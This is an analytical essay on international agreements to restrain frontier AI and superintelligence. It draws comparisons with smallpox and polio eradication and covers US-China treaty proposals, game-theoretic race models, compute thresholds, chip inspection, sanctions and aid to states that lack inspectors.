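The MIRI draft starts with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, and adds the rest later. Every state that joins belongs to a coalition, but those two alone make up its first Executive Council. The council has to agree unanimously before it acts, and either country can veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. Council members fund the regular budget. Other powerful states may get seats later, but Scher and colleagues keep the number small so that the coalition can change its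 rules quickly as the technology changes. They want every country to join eventually and expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all of them.

Getting the United States and China to agree would be difficult. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. The draft agreement requires much of that access. For any training run above 10²² operations, a developer would have to show its training code and data to the coalition's staff, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues admit the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. Chatham House thinks serious governance may come only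 after a crisis.

An agreement among fewer countries could begin sooner. In Belfield's plan, countries could import the most advanced chips only if they met common safety rules, and the United States and its allies could develop frontier AI together. Agreements with adversaries would come last. This could work while the allies control the supply of chips, but it would begin without China, which is already one of the two leading AI powers.

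Companies could also act without waiting for governments. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories individually adopt "common limits", based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but described drawbacks in the measure, which leaves out the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The proposal includes no penalty for a laboratory that ignores the limits.

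Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and they want quick results on incident reporting, risk management and verification, according to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Others can still join.

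The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories could still learn from one another's incident reports, because each report helps even if other companies share none. They are much less able to prevent dangerous weights from becoming public, because companies that did not sign can release them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Ergo all come from such companies.

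## What changes when the weak link is able but unwilling

India wanted to eradicate smallpox but lacked the skills, so outsiders could complete the work by supplying them. A state that can build frontier AI already has the chips, money and engineers. If it stays outside an agreement, it probably expects to gain from building it, and the kind of help India received would not persuade it to join.

Fear might lead an unwilling government to hold back. A dangerous AI system could harm the state that built it as well as everyone else, so even a selfish government has some reason for restraint. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the government thinks the harm is.

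### Two states and a shared risk

Suppose two states can each build a very powerful AI system. A state that goes ahead alone gains 20. If both go ahead, they compete away most of the advantage and gain 5 each. A state that abstains gains 0. But if either goes ahead, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each state loses 200, whether or not it went ahead itself. The table shows each state's average result after subtracting 200 × p.

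| What the states do | p = 20 per cent | p = 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0 each | 0 each |
| One goes ahead alone | −20 for that state, −40 for the other | 10 for that state, −10 for the other |
| Both go ahead | −35 each | −5 each |

With p at 20 per cent, a state does best to abstain if its rival abstains, because going ahead would leave it at −20. If its rival goes ahead, the state faces the danger anyway, and joining in leaves it at −35 instead of −40. The states are therefore in a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one where both abstain and one where both go ahead. Each state should abstain if it thinks the other is at least 20 per cent likely to abstain.

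With p at 5 per cent, each state does better by going ahead, whatever its rival does. Going ahead brings it 10 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and −5 instead of −10 if the rival goes ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states go ahead and end up at −5, although both would have had 0 if both had abstained.

The change comes when the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, where a state's average loss from a disaster equals the 20 it gains by going ahead alone. Just above that point, an agreement still requires a lot of trust. At 11 per cent, a state should abstain only if it thinks its rival is at least 71 per cent likely to abstain too. Below 2.5 per cent, both states do better by racing than by abstaining together, so neither wants an agreement.

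The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 20 per cent and the other at 5. The less worried government goes ahead whatever its rival does. The more worried one expects this and goes ahead too, because it would be worse off standing aside. The less worried government therefore decides the result for both, much as the country with the lowest vaccination coverage does in an eradication campaign.

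Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The switch at 10 per cent depends on invented payoffs, but experts' actual opinions differ so much that two governments could easily believe they were playing different games.

The example probably makes racing look better than it is, because it assumes that a second project adds no risk. If a second project raised p by more than 2.5 percentage points, the added risk would outweigh the 5 that the project brings, and a state would do better not to race even if its rival did. Two projects cutting corners to beat each other could well add that much risk.

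Rivalry can lead a state to build superintelligence even when it thinks the danger is high. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine a United States that expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it abstains, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race could provoke a nuclear war, and that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race. If so, American policy may be creating some of the rivalry it is meant to counter.

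### Whether fear could make capable states willing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence, that rivals will build it if we don't, defeats itself. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would overpower any army. If they are right, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it, and a rival that expected to lose the race might attack that state's data centres first. States should therefore prefer restraint as long as they expect it from others.

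In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. The argument works well against anyone who expects superintelligence to bring total military dominance, but it is weaker against a government that expects large but ordinary gains and a small risk.

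*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how much two states must fear a catastrophe before they pause. Each state can race, which brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes that chance but slows it down. If the states are equally capable, the winner gains everything and a small lead counts for a lot, the model's formulas imply that both race when they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

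The trailing state is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states behave alike, it pauses whenever its rival does. The rival, however, keeps racing unless it considers a catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The weak link in an AI agreement may therefore be a capable state in second place.

These thresholds look low for a catastrophe that could include human extinction. But in the model, a state that pauses can still win later without risk, and a permanent ban would remove that chance. The model also assumes that both states face the same known danger. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the danger for future work, although one sceptical government could be enough to start a race. They also expect a stable pause to be less likely with more than two contenders.

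Dasdan (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that going ahead is plausibly the better choice whatever rivals do, because a state gains a decisive lead if they hold back and avoids falling behind if they don't. Dasdan concedes that the argument is informal, and reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a prisoner's dilemma in only part of the range they studied and a coordination game elsewhere. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is more about how much danger governments see than about game theory.

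Roussel and colleagues think governments see more of the risk from AI than they used to. They point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and to the safety institutes that several governments have since founded. These steps show concern, but a government can fund an institute and keep racing to develop AI. The leaders of the two main AI powers also talk about the risk differently. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping says it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

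The United States and China have still managed some cooperation. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November they agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

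*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, finds that governments increasingly worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It describes loss of control as the most debated of the four, which weakens the argument from shared fear. The other three come largely from misuse, so they give a government reason to keep powerful models away from terrorists but much less reason to stop building them itself.

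Smallpox was killing people every year, so no government had to be persuaded that it was dangerous. Governments have to judge the danger of superintelligence from arguments and from the behaviour of weaker systems. A serious accident could change their minds quickly. Until then, shared fear is a possible but unreliable basis for an agreement among capable states.

### What a payment would have to cover

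Donors to an eradication campaign pay for work that an endemic country could not otherwise do. Anyone paying a capable state to abstain would have to offer at least as much as that state could gain by going ahead.

In the example where the governments disagree, the sceptical one thinks it would gain 10 by going ahead while its rival abstained. The worried government could offer it slightly more than 10 to abstain. The worried government would then end up at about −10, much better than the −35 it expects from a race. If both governments put the risk at 5 per cent, each would want more than 10 from the other, and the payments would cancel out. Payment is therefore more useful when governments disagree about the danger than when both expect the same gain from going ahead alone.

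Paying governments to join also gives them a reason to exaggerate their reluctance. A government worried about AI could pretend to be sceptical of the risks to get paid, and nobody could check what it believed. Districts could demand electricity in return for allowing polio vaccination, but only because there was already a campaign to obstruct, whereas a government can start an AI project just to sell its cancellation. If it is paid in cash, it can spend the money on another AI project.

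Some proposals instead offer states a share in AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe plans to distribute AI technology among members, or to build the most advanced systems in a joint international laboratory. A joint laboratory would give capable states part of what they would otherwise race for, but it would still build the dangerous system. With the gain of 20 split equally between the two states in the example, the project would be better than abstaining only if cooperation kept the risk of disaster below 5 per cent.

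The recipient also has to trust the payer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the precedent of the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions. A state that gave up frontier AI in return for future benefits could lose those benefits in the same way, and by then might have fallen too far behind to resume development.

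### A number in place of zero cases

Smallpox campaigners could all recognise success, because zero cases meant the same thing in every country. An AI agreement would first have to settle what it forbids. The model treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so in practice the treaty sets numerical computing limits and treats unauthorised training above them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

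Governments don't agree on a computing threshold. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, whereas GCSP sees several countries' rules converging on roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, at least 100 times higher. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below that range. GCSP recognises that the range would have to change as algorithms improve, and would combine it with evidence of what a system can do.

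Tests of dangerous abilities, however, are hard to turn into a common rule. Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing experiments whose results would persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify steps such as a pause. Such results would be closer to a confirmed case of smallpox as evidence that action is needed.

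*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the two governments' dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, but the model treaty uses it for something that does not yet exist. Negotiators could therefore agree to restrain superintelligence and mean different things by it.

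Countries could still coordinate around an imperfect threshold. The smallpox programme chose its 80 per cent vaccination target partly for convenience, and the target helped to organise the work. But where it proved too low, people kept falling ill and the campaign could change its methods. If an AI threshold is too high, there might be no clear evidence of the mistake until the disaster it was meant to prevent has happened.

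### Inspecting chips

Smallpox left scars that inspectors could find years later, but a secret training run leaves no such mark on a population. The nearest comparison is testing sewage for polio, because chips and electricity use can show that someone is doing a lot of computing, but not exactly what kind.

The draft treaty would require members to declare the location of any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could watch the sites in person, install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours.

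Sixteen of these chips, running at their theoretical top speed, would take about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster is not much use for the largest projects at present. But the same chips could in just over a week reach 10²² operations, the level at which members would have to report a training run. Somebody could break the reporting rule without owning enough chips to fall under the inspection rule. As algorithms improve, such hidden runs would also produce more capable models.

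Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects the owner's secrets but makes it harder to tell forbidden work from permitted work.

That compromise is central to most arms control. Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms-control agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence could avoid this problem, because such a project would look different from ordinary AI work and would not yet be part of the economy. Dasdan disagrees because the same models, methods and chips serve civilian and military purposes.

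Dasdan's description fits 2026 better. Companies approach superintelligence by making their general-purpose products more capable, so inspectors have no clearly separate project to look for. Katzke and Futerman themselves warned that control would become harder if better algorithms made the necessary training runs much smaller. Kaplan now attributes recent capability gains mainly to algorithms. Inspecting the largest data centres would still be worthwhile, because computing power remains important and is hard to hide on that scale. Inspections would catch a large open violation much more reliably than a small secret one.

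### An organisation that rivals would let in

The WHO was almost 20 years old when the intensified smallpox programme began, and it already worked with most endemic countries. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also had an existing agency to carry out its inspections. The draft treaty's annotations note that AI has no such body, so members would have to create one while negotiating everything else.

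Governments would also have to trust the inspecting body with much more valuable information. A list of villages with smallpox was of little use to a rival, whereas AI inspectors would see training code and could ask for copies of unfinished models. The draft agreement would limit the danger by recording who looks at the data and letting the inspected country reject individual inspectors assigned to surprise visits. A government that feared espionage might still refuse, even if it had no violations to hide.

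The two treaty proposals give the capable states different amounts of control. In the model treaty, a majority of a 15-member council could order a surprise inspection, and none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have a veto. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of the United States and China, where both would have to agree. This gives the two leading powers more reason to join, but it leaves the organisation unable to act against either of them. The two countries might never join the model treaty, because its council could overrule them.

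A more modest arrangement could follow the smallpox programme's practice of dividing specimens between Atlanta and Moscow. American and Chinese experts could examine evidence from the same AI incident and compare their conclusions. The new incident channel might make this possible, if both sides use it. GCSP suggests that serious incidents, including theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant losses of control, be reported within about 72 hours. Such reports would reveal much less than an inspection of training code, and they could build some of the trust that a stronger organisation would need.

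### Pressure on states that refuse

An eradication campaign could not punish a country by withholding polio vaccine, because the virus would then spread further. Withholding AI chips, by contrast, deprives the refusing state of something it wants and makes it less able to build the system that others fear. This is the clearest way an AI agreement would be easier to enforce than an eradication campaign.

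Belfield's plan would allow advanced chips only to countries with certified regulation. The draft treaty would also restrict supply. It would normally deny outsiders AI chips and the machines for making them, and would require special permission to sell them other advanced chips. Since only a few companies can make the necessary equipment, such controls could delay most countries for years. They would have less effect on a state that already has large stocks of chips, can smuggle them in or is learning to make its own, and long restrictions encourage such a state to learn.

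The draft goes much further if chip controls fail. Members would normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the country responsible had joined the agreement. A member that used force would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

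But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the state under attack would have made no such promise. The draft extends the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which refers to an armed attack, to cover a training run that has not yet harmed anyone. Many governments would reject that reading. If the refusing state had nuclear weapons, the risk of war would be a bigger problem than its legal objections. Katzke and Futerman describe an attack on a rival's data centres as one way an AI race could lead to war between great powers.

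Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China together could draw in or suppress any other developer. That is plausible for most countries, given the two powers' combined control over markets, chips and military power. But this doesn't help if one of the two is the unwilling state. Sanctions on either would be costly for everyone, and force would be extremely dangerous. Enforcement would work best against the states that are least able to build a dangerous system.

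Penalties can be moderate only if inspections are good. In the example with a 5 per cent risk, a state gains 10 by breaking an agreement that its rival keeps. To deter that state, the penalty has to exceed 20 if inspectors have an even chance of catching it, and 100 if they have a one-in-ten chance. Weak inspections therefore push an agreement towards penalties so severe that nobody may believe they would be imposed.

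### Protection without a last case

Smallpox eradication could pay for itself because countries eventually stopped vaccinating. By contrast, members of an agreement against superintelligence would have to keep inspecting chips and forgoing the benefits of stronger AI for as long as the danger lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades. As algorithms improved each year, they would make violations easier and could make them more tempting.

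Members could hand over or destroy chips, as laboratories did with their smallpox samples, but they could not hand over what researchers know. The draft treaty would therefore ban some research into better algorithms and chips. Its international staff could interview researchers who had worked in banned fields and track where they work. The annotations cite a 2025 estimate by David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. It might be possible to watch a group that small, but others can learn the same skills, and some countries would find the surveillance intolerable.

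A member could also change its mind and leave. The draft would allow this after 12 months' notice if the member gave up or disabled its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. A state that left because it wanted superintelligence would have little reason to meet that condition. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. As with the Soviet smallpox weapon, the advantage of breaking the rules would grow as others gave up their defences or fell behind.

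The agreement could end well if researchers found a way to build superintelligence safely, and Scher and colleagues intend their proposed agreement to last only until then. But members would have to agree that the method worked, and a state close to success would be tempted to decide too early that it did. Roussel and colleagues expect a state to pause only until it would gain more from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work. A temporary agreement could therefore become least stable as researchers got close to a safe method.

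### States that want safety but lack inspectors

Some weak links in AI would be willing to cooperate. A country may host data centres that foreign companies built there for cheap land or electricity, while its government has nobody who can tell what the chips are doing or whether thieves could copy a model's weights. Such a country may gain little from a dangerous project on its territory and would share in any disaster. Its position is much closer to India's than to a leading AI power's.

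The model treaty's obligations would be heavy for such a government. Within 120 days it would have to find every large group of AI chips in the country and register each group's location, type and size, and any serial numbers. It would also have to update the register every 90 days and run an agency that can recognise and punish forbidden research. A willing government could miss those deadlines because it lacked engineers.

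Aid in the style of the smallpox campaign fits this problem well. Blomquist and colleagues want basic safety and monitoring capacity wherever companies develop or use AI. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal for regional safety institutes to support states that lack enough experts. The model treaty would let members contribute voluntarily to training and equipment, loosely following the international network of nuclear-security support centres. Several small countries could share a regional team of inspectors, just as experienced smallpox staff moved to Ethiopia after finishing their work in Asia.

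Donors would have good reason to send people and equipment instead of cash, since a government short of specialists may not be able to afford to hire them. They could also help from home. Belfield proposes that American companies report large computing jobs in the data centres they own abroad, which would reveal some of what the host government cannot see for itself. These reports should supplement local inspectors, because a host that depends entirely on foreign reports cannot check them.

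If an agreement cut off chips to every country without certified regulation before offering help, it would punish countries that wanted to comply but could not. Blomquist and colleagues describe a fear that poorer countries will lose access to AI's benefits and have no say in its rules, and such a cutoff would confirm it. Donors could offer these countries both inspectors and computing time at inspected sites, much as the polio programme helped with routine immunisation in Bihar.

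Some governments might accept the equipment and still ignore violations, because data centres bring them investment and tax revenue. Offering inspectors would help donors identify these governments. A government that welcomes inspectors and gives them access probably lacked only the means. A refusal is harder to interpret. Somalia kept WHO staff away because it was hiding an outbreak, while Ethiopia kept them away because a few officials were protecting their malaria programme.
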